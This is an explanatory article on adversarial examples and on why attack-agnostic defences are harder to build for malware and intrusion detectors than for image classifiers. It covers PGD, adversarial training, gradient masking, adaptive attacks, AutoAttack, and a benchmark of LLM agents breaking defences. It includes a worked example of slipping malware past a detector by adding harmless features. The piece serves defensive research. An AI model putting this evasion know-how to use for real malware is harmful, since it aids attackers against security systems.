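# Attack-agnostic defences against adversarial examples, and why they are harder to build for cyber security than for vision

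## What are adversarial examples, and how do security classifiers meet them?

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might sort photographs into cats and dogs, or files into harmless and malicious ones. The best-known adversarial examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, but adversarial spam came earlier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first work to 1988 and to studies of simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks too.

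Some defences need examples of an attack to resist it. An attack-agnostic defence is meant to resist every attack, including ones nobody has tried. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) argued that such defences are harder to build in cyber security than elsewhere because nobody knows how to measure a security classifier's robustness. To judge that argument, readers need to know how attacks work and what a security classifier receives as input.

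### Scores, thresholds and the search for a change

A malware detector usually takes a list of numbers describing a file, combines them into a single score, and labels the file malicious if the score exceeds a threshold. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights learned in training. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2017) describes an Android malware detector of this kind, first presented in 2014. Each number in its list is 1 if the app has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the sum of the weights of the features present.

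An example with invented weights shows how an attack on such a detector works. Suppose an app asks for permission to send text messages (weight 1.1), reads the phone's identity number (0.6) and starts itself whenever the phone boots (0.4). Its score is 2.1, above the threshold of 1.0, so the detector flags it. The malware's author cannot remove any of these features, because the malware needs them, but can add harmless ones that the detector associates with ordinary apps: the address of a popular website (−0.5), a component name common in legitimate software (−0.4) and a request for the touchscreen (−0.3). Adding all three lowers the score to 0.9, and the app passes as benign. Adding only the two with the largest effect lowers it to 1.2, and the detector still flags the app.

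Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013, wrote this down as a constrained search. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where g is the score, d is some measure of how far the altered input lies from the original, and d_max is the attacker's budget. In the Android example d counts added features; a budget of three is enough and a budget of two is not. Other researchers turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that flips the label. Biggio and colleagues preferred the lowest score within the budget for a practical reason: a defender can stop an input that only just slips under the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. At 0.85, the app scoring 0.9 is malware again. The price is that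 some honest apps will now score above the threshold too.

The search is easy for a linear classifier, because the weights show which changes help most. For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input number changes. The gradient depends on the input, so the attacker changes the input slightly, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

### Norm limits and projected gradient descent

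For images, the budget has to be small enough that the picture still looks the same. A limit is necessary because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Researchers call all the altered versions they assume an attacker can produce the perturbation set. For images, they nearly always define this set by a norm, a measure of the size of a change.

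The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the common limits for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The L-infinity limit lets every colour value shift by up to 8 of its 255 steps at the same time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them shifts each by a little over 2 steps. An attacker could also stay within the L2 limit by changing only one value, by half its range, but that would exceed the L-infinity limit.

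*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small changes can do harm. If each of n input numbers moves by ε in whichever direction helps the attacker, and the average weight has size m, a linear score moves by ε × m × n. With 3,072 values, an average weight of 0.01 and ε at 8/255, changing one value shifts the score by about 0.0003, and changing all of them shifts it by nearly 1. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no single value moves by more than ε. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong once every pixel had moved by a quarter of its range in the worst direction.

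Neural networks are not linear, so one step in the direction of the gradient is a rough guess. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, improves the guess by repetition. It works with the loss, a number that is high when the classifier favours a wrong label, and it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point inside the perturbation set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
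3. Move each value by a fixed small step, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. If a value has strayed beyond the limit, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, one round under an L-infinity limit is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size, S the set of allowed changes, L the loss, θ the classifier's parameters, y the correct label and Π the projection. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 under a limit of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Seven such steps could carry a value 14 away from where it began, so the projection does real work.

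PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence covers one type of attack within one perturbation set, and they acknowledged that there could be isolated worse points that gradients do not lead to.

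### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples generated against it. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training data. Mądry and colleagues instead posed a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for each training input x with label y. The outer part is the training, which adjusts θ to lower the average of these worst losses over the data D. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem, training takes one step on the altered images, and the cycle repeats with fresh attacks on the updated classifier. This is slow because every training step has to wait for a seven-step attack.

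The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues replaced PGD with the one-step attack at the same limit, the network learned to handle the one-step examples but had no resistance to PGD. Their larger CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD, correctly labelled 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack and 87.3% of unaltered images, against 95.2% of unaltered images after ordinary training. Results have improved a lot since then. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% under a standard battery of four attacks and 93.6% on unaltered images, which is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

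The same formula applies to malware almost unchanged. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) replaces the norm limit with a set Δ(x), which contains the changes to program x that leave its behaviour intact. A computer can instantly check whether a pixel's value has changed by more than 8 steps, but deciding which changes belong in Δ(x) is much harder.

### What the attacker knows

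NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for instance, know which features a detector uses but not its parameters.

Black-box attackers can still estimate the gradient if the system returns a score, by making small changes to the input and measuring how the score changes. If it returns only a label, they can train a surrogate (their own stand-in classifier), attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and try the resulting examples on the target. Biggio and colleagues suggested labelling the surrogate's training data by querying the target, so that the surrogate resembles it more closely. McFadden and colleagues trained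 an attack program on surrogates, then let it query seven Android detectors that returned only a benign or malicious label. On average, it got 78.8% of the malware past them.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use. In the Android example, a defender who lowers the threshold to 0.85 stops the app that scores 0.9, but an attacker who knows about the change adds a fourth harmless feature and gets through again. NIST notes that defences in this field have often done well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, so it recommends testing against strong adaptive attacks. Few real attackers have white-box access, but defenders test with it because they have it themselves, and because when a poorly informed attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the detector is robust or the attacker just didn't find a way in.

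### What a detector receives

An image classifier receives the same grid of colour values that people see when they look at the picture. Security classifiers use several kinds of input, most of which are summaries of the real object.

Some malware detectors take a file's raw bytes as input. Programs range from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, but many classifiers accept inputs of only one size. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 100-megabyte program with malicious code near the end. If the detector truncates the file to fit, the remaining bytes are identical to those of the harmless original.

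More often, software first converts the file into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. For Windows programs the usual format is EMBER, which dates from 2018. According to *RawMal-TF* (2025), its features include header fields, counts of each byte value, section names and sizes, text strings and imported Windows functions. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended the format to 2,568 numbers. Eighty-eight of them record errors and warnings from parsing the file, since malicious programs are often malformed.

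Drebin is still the standard for Android. Arp and colleagues collected eight sets of strings from each app, including the permissions and hardware it requests, the sensitive functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. This gave about 545,000 possible features across their collection. They represented each app as a vector of ones and zeros, nearly all zeros.

Both formats describe a program without running it. Other detectors run the program in a controlled environment and record its API calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or writing to it. Their input is a sequence of these calls. A network intrusion detector, which looks for attacks in traffic, may examine individual packets or flow statistics, such as how long a connection lasted, how many packets went each way, and how many bytes they carried.

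How easily an attacker can change a classifier's input depends on which features it uses. Appending text to the end of a Windows program changes its byte counts and strings, usually without affecting what the program does. Rosenberg and colleagues found this much easier than adding API calls, which required a purpose-built tool. Images have no such difference, because every pixel is equally easy to edit.

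### Detection, false alarms and attack success

Two rates describe a detector's performance when nobody is attacking it. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious inputs that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the detection threshold raises both, so neither rate is informative without the other. Drebin detected 94% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the baseline detector of Joyce and colleagues detected 94.48% of the malware in a much newer and larger collection at the same false-positive rate.

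At a false-positive rate of 1%, a company that scans a million benign files a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses require a rate below 0.1%. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the original EMBER model's developers reported a detection rate above 92.99% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, on files from 2017.

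The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that a classifier gets wrong after an attack. If a detector catches 940 of 1,000 malicious files, and 705 of those 940 evade it once the attacker has altered them, the attack success rate is 75%. Vision researchers more often report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. We can convert between the two measures if images that the classifier already got wrong stay wrong. On that assumption, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under attack, had an attack success rate of about 48%, and the best model in Bunzel's comparison has a rate of about 20%.

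### Two kinds of attacker

In vision, the attacker is usually a researcher. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that the field has no real adversary, with a few exceptions such as deepfakes. Those exceptions have grown. NIST cites more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020, many by people seeking unemployment benefits. These people wore masks or held up pictures of someone else, and did not need to keep pixel changes below 8/255.

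Ransomware earns its author nothing if an antivirus product stops it, or if the alteration that fooled the antivirus product also broke the program. An image is still valid after a pixel changes, but changing one byte of a program may crash it, and replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads a file may leave ransomware that encrypts nothing. It hardly matters to the author whether the altered file looks like the original, so they can add megabytes of harmless material if that helps, as long as the program still works. Researchers have since tried to formalise the conditions a working program must meet.

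Such attackers do not need to use gradients either. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake login pages used to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was uncertain about, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

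## What does it mean for a defence to be attack-agnostic?

An attack-agnostic defence "works against all types of attack methods" and does not need adversarial examples generated by an attack, according to *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a defence attack-specific if it needs examples generated by an attack to resist that attack. Rosenberg and colleagues repeated the definition in their 2021 survey and preferred attack-agnostic defences because they are more general.

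The definition combines a fact about how people build a defence (whether they need examples of attacks) with a claim about how well it works (whether it resists every attack). It is easy to build a defence without looking at any attacks but hard to make it resist all of them, so a defence often has the first property without the second.

### Six defences and their labels

The 2019 study covered six defences for a malware detector that reads a program's API calls in order. The detector was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps information from earlier steps. Rosenberg and colleagues used calls recorded from 500,000 files, half of them malicious. Their attacks added at most 93 calls to each stretch of 140, and never removed or changed the malware's own calls. Without a defence, the white-box attack succeeded every time.

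The table gives their label for each defence and the share of altered malware it caught. Both attackers know everything about the detector, but only the adaptive one knows about the defence.

| Defence | How it works | Label | Caught, attacker unaware of defence | Caught, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | Merges API calls with similar functions and checks whether the score changes | Agnostic | 87% | 39% |
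| Defence sequence-GAN | Generates typical call sequences and classifies the one closest to the input | Agnostic | 50% | 13% |
| Nearest neighbour | Classifies the closest training example instead of the input | Agnostic | 89% | 12% |
| Ensemble | Combines nine networks that read different stretches of the sequence | Agnostic | 86% | 23% |
| Adversarial signatures | Flags runs of five calls that occur only in adversarial examples | Specific | 75% | 12% |
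| Adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples to the training data | Specific | 48% | 11% |

None of the four agnostic defences comes close to resisting all attacks. Two of them, the nearest-neighbour and GAN defences, also depend on the assumption that the attacker changes the malware so little that it still resembles other malware. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither works against larger changes.

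A defence can also change from attack-agnostic to attack-specific with little change in performance. A simpler ensemble, in which all nine networks read the same stretch, caught 48% of the altered malware from the unaware attacker and 20% from the adaptive one. When Rosenberg and colleagues also trained its networks on adversarial examples, the ensemble became attack-specific by their definition, and it caught 48% and 21% respectively.

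The 2021 survey also counts distillation as attack-agnostic. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, which tends to hide the gradients an attacker would follow. But an attacker who works from a surrogate model doesn't need those gradients.

### Agnostic to what?

A defender may be ignorant of several different things, and "all attacks" could refer to any of them.

Attacks can differ in the algorithm they use to search a given perturbation set. For example, an image classifier trained against PGD at a limit of 8/255 may face another gradient method, or a black-box attack, at the same limit.

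The defender may also not know the perturbation set. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) formalises this case. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the defender trains against, and T(x) the set available to the attacker. The attacker is foreseen if T(x) lies inside S(x), and unforeseen if T(x) contains all of S(x) and more. If the defender trains with a norm limit of 8/255, an attacker limited to 4/255 is foreseen and one limited to 16/255 is unforeseen. An attacker who can only rotate pictures is neither, because rotated pictures mostly lie outside the norm limit. One who can either rotate pictures or change pixels within that limit is unforeseen.

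The 2021 survey treats resistance to attackers who know the defence as a separate challenge from resistance to all attacks, though the definition of "attack-agnostic" does not mention the attacker's knowledge. In the 2019 results, that knowledge mattered more than whether a defence was labelled attack-agnostic. Rosenberg and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks are harder to carry out on programs than on images, but their own adaptive attacks got at least 61% of the malware past every defence in the table. They also argued that a defence which stops only simpler attacks is still better than none, which seems right.

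One common type of defence is an input transformation, which alters the input before classifying it, for instance by reducing the number of colours in a picture. Another is a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated perturbation set alters the classifier's decision.

| Defence | Any search algorithm? | Any perturbation set? | An attacker who knows the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes in aim, without proof | No, it trains against a chosen set | Yes in aim, since the training attack has full access to the classifier |
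| Input transformation | Only if it removes whatever change the algorithm finds | States no set, but often assumes small changes | Often not |
| Certificate | Yes, by proof | No, the proof covers only the stated set | Yes, by proof |

Adversarial training fits the original definition badly. Under that definition, it is attack-specific because it trains on adversarial examples. Yet in the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the goal is to minimise the loss at the worst point in the perturbation set, and that point is the same whichever algorithm finds it. If training succeeds, the classifier resists even algorithms unknown to the defender.

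The 2019 study tested a weaker version of adversarial training. Rosenberg and colleagues added a single set of 14,000 adversarial examples to the training data, half made with a black-box attack and half with a white-box attack, without continuing to attack the updated classifier as Mądry and colleagues had. The retrained detector caught only 12% of the malware altered by the black-box attack, even though that attack had supplied half of the examples. This result is poor evidence about adversarial training with fresh attacks at every step.

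Even that stronger version comes with no guarantee. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, noted that nobody had proved adversarial training protects new inputs, even against the attack algorithm used in training. Experiments on deep networks had found that it often does not.

### Why no defence can resist everything

A detector that flags every file resists every evasion attack, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless file. Giving the same output after a file is changed is only valuable if the file's true label stays the same.

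Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that robust image classifiers can suffer from a milder form of this fault. Write f for the classifier and O for the label that people give. Starting from a correctly classified image x, an altered image x* within distance ε is

- a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that the true label has not changed;
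- an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), where O(x*) is still a valid label.

Sensitivity-based adversarial examples are the familiar kind. To create an invariance-based example, Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier that is too insensitive still classifies it as a 3.

Both kinds arise because the distance between two images is an unreliable guide to whether they have the same true label. Suppose a small change to an image alters its true label, while a larger change does not. If the defender sets the limit below the smaller change, the larger one may still fool the classifier. If the limit is high enough to cover the larger change, a classifier that satisfies it must also give the same label after the smaller change, and so gets that image wrong. A perfect measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr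 and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% for all changes up to 0.4 per pixel. They made 100 altered digits within that limit automatically and 50 by hand, and asked 40 people to label samples of them. The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automatic examples, but agreed with the people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label, which people no longer gave to many of these images.

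Robust training made the problem worse. At a limit of 0.3, the automatic method changed 21 digits enough that people labelled them differently. An ordinary network agreed with the new label on a third of them, and a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. The sample is small, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of limits, those trained at larger limits agreed with people less often. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat.

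Digit recognition was the only vision task where anyone had achieved robustness to such large changes, so the fault is probably less serious at the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. That limit cannot be raised indefinitely, though, because changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images in work that Tramèr and colleagues cite.

One could drop the perturbation set and let the attacker submit any input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) explains why an ordinary classifier can have no guarantee on its error rate in that case. The training data may be no help in classifying inputs that look nothing like them. An attacker who finds a single error can also submit the same input repeatedly, which pushes the error rate towards 100%.

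Guarantees are possible if the classifier can abstain and the defender can examine a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then searches for another classifier that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. Rejectron rejects the test inputs on which the two disagree, because the training data cannot determine which is correct. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

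With n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate on test inputs plus the rejection rate on ordinary inputs is at most of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. A similar bound on errors holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training data, the algorithm and h. However, the attacker must choose the test inputs before Rejectron chooses what to reject. The correct labelling rule must also be one of the available classifiers and must not change.

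However, Rejectron may reject most of the test inputs if they differ greatly from the training data. This could be less of a problem for a mail filter that sets doubtful messages aside for review than for an antivirus product that has to allow or block a file at once.

Later work removes the need for a batch. In *sequential* prediction, inputs arrive one at a time and the attacker inserts arbitrary ones among them. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) shows that, for every class of finite VC dimension, errors and needless abstentions can both grow more slowly than the number of inputs if the attacker chooses the insertions in advance. For attackers who react to the classifier, the general case was still open in February 2026. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) extends a lower bound that grows with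 the square root of the number of inputs to richer classes.

### Learning when the perturbation set is unknown

Suppose instead that the attacker is limited to a perturbation set unknown to the defender, and that the classifier must always answer. Montasser and colleagues asked what a learning algorithm can achieve if it can learn about the set only through attacks.

In their main model, the algorithm has a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that no allowed change fools the classifier or returns a change that does. The simplest results also assume that some classifier in the class H under consideration is right on every allowed version of every input. Their basic algorithm, CycleRobust, uses an online learner, which updates its classifier after each mistake:

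1. Take the online learner's current classifier and a training example, and query the oracle.
2. If the oracle returns a successful attack, give the altered input and its correct label to the online learner, which updates the classifier.
3. Go on to the next example, and keep cycling through the training data until a complete pass produces no successful attack.

The procedure must stop if the online learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. The smallest limit that any online learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the class, lit(H). For example, a detector might flag files whose score exceeds a threshold, with a million possible thresholds. If the learner always tries the middle threshold not yet ruled out, each mistake eliminates about half of the remaining ones, so it makes at most about 20 mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number, no learner can guarantee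 a limit, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

To reach an error rate of at most ε under attack, with probability at least 1 − δ, CycleRobust needs

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{lit}(H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

training examples and m × lit(H) oracle queries. Montasser and colleagues also proved that an infinite Littlestone dimension makes the task impossible in this model. The defender could know everything about ordinary inputs and would still have to find out which perturbation set the attacker has, and the number of queries for that has no upper limit.

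Knowing the perturbation set makes a large difference. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that a learner who knows the set needs at most a constant factor more training examples than ordinary learning does. The result holds for every perturbation set and every class of finite VC dimension, including the real-valued threshold. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the same slightly earlier for the case where a perfectly robust classifier exists. Both proofs assume a routine that finds the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the training data, which adversarial training only approximates.

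Not knowing the set therefore mainly increases the number of attack queries needed. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues presented a second algorithm that required a number of training examples independent of the Littlestone dimension, but its number of queries grew exponentially with other measures of the class's complexity. Montasser's new method makes that growth polynomial, though the factor lit(H) remains.

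All of these oracle methods are attack-specific by Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, because they learn from successful attacks. The learning algorithm works for any perturbation set, but Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that building the oracle requires specifying the set. Perfect oracles are generally impractical. With an imperfect one such as PGD, their guarantee covers only future attacks by the same program, and only if that program does not adapt.

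They also considered a defender who faces a real attacker and updates the classifier after every successful attack. The number of successful attacks is then at most lit(H), whatever the perturbation set. An antivirus company that analyses missed malware and sends out updates does something similar, although the theorem applies only if the company discovers every miss. The bound can be too large to be much use. A linear detector with 545,000 features, about as many as Drebin's, and 32 bits for each weight has around 17 million bits of parameters, and the halving argument allows one successful attack per bit, or up to around 17 million attacks.

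Without an oracle or a live attacker, the defender has to extrapolate from known attacks. Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final layer, and bounded the extra loss under an unforeseen attacker:

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big].$$

L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the defender's set S and the attacker's set T, and ρ and σ limit how quickly the loss and the final layer can change. The expectation measures how far the features can move within T. A defender who does not know T cannot calculate this expectation, so Dai and colleagues assume a function that links it to the same quantity over S. For some attackers, such as those who can make unlimited changes, the resulting bound may be infinite.

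## How can resistance to untried attacks be measured in vision?

Robust accuracy, the usual measure in vision, comes from testing a classifier with known attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, pointed out that any error in such tests overstates robustness. If an attack fools a classifier by moving an image a distance of 0.3, the smallest change that would have worked is 0.3 or less. This is an upper bound, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Similarly, a classifier that gets 60% of images right under one attack would get at most 60% right under the worst allowed changes, but the test doesn't measure how much lower, if at all, its accuracy would be.

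Measured robustness can depend heavily on which attacks the tester uses. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked one CIFAR-10 network in four ways. The network labelled 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, and one attack did not lower that figure at all. The other three lowered it to 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. The network labelled only 18.50% of images correctly under all four attacks, whereas its designers had reported 52.4%. A tester who used only the ineffective attack would have thought the network perfectly robust, and a fifth attack might bring the figure below 18.50%.

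### Gradient masking

That network has an unusual component called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to how they will change. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that the designers intended this. The effect is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist close to the image, but the gradient no longer leads to them, so PGD and similar attacks fail.

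Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined how common masked gradients were among nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

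Some of the seven contained a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In its original tests, the encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the classifier's output, but replaced its sudden jumps with smooth ramps to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had lowered the network's resistance. This happened because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

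Other defences relied on randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered an attack over a larger range of random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell to zero. A third group of defences passed the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. An approximation was usually enough to break these defences too.

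Of the two defences that did not mask gradients, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept its 47% accuracy. The other was a variant whose designers had tested it properly and so claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the usual limit.

Gradient masking often leaves traces. The designers of thermometer encoding had found that a black-box attack lowered accuracy to 67% while their white-box attack left it at 80%, which makes no sense if the white-box attack is working, because an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues listed four other warning signs:

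- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- A much larger limit does not raise the attack's success.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the signs do not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning when they published the list.

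### Adaptive evaluation

The obvious remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues add that the attack must be designed after the defence is final, which they compare to keeping test data separate from training data. If the designers change the defence in response, the old attack no longer counts and someone must design a new one.

Researchers took up the advice quickly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Most of the thirteen added no robustness.

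Many of the designers' attacks had failed because they were reused from work on an earlier defence, without any check that they suited the new one. Others maximised a loss that was poorly matched to the attack's goal, so even finding the highest possible loss might not have changed the label. The successful attacks were simpler and used only well-known tools. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

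Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they had selected and reported every one, so they were not choosing the ones that happened to break. This is good evidence that a designer's own adaptive attack is a weak test. A designer has to look hard for a flaw in something they hope is sound, while an outsider has an easier job because one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness. The result is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas.

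### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

1. A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and restarts from the best point found so far.
2. The same search with a different loss.
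3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them is no protection.

The second attack deals with a simple form of masking. Suppose a classifier gives its top three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but it becomes so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

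$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −4/8, or −0.5, before and after the multiplication. The choice of loss can decide the result. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under the first attack and 41.16% under the second.

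Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involved no randomness. It gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the other model, it came within 0.03 points of the designers' result, which they had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while several newer defences whose designers had claimed better results scored well below it.

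AutoAttack made results comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score defences and had more than 120 models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also lists the best known estimate of each model's accuracy, which may come from another attack. This is sensible because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that isn't adapted to each defence, so it can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. Croce and Hein themselves recommended it as the minimum test for a new defence.

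### Can AI agents do the attacking?

If an expert has to design the adaptive attack for each defence, most defences will never face a good attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents built on large language models could do the expert's work. They note that later analysis had already shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 that proposed suitably different defences and came with code. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which uses code rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must produce altered images that fool the defence. They count a defence as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy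 by more than half.

In March 2025, the best agent on the real defences used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51, as well as 13 of the 24 course exercises. An agent based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but fewer of the real defences, so results on the exercises' tidy code were a poor guide to results on research code.

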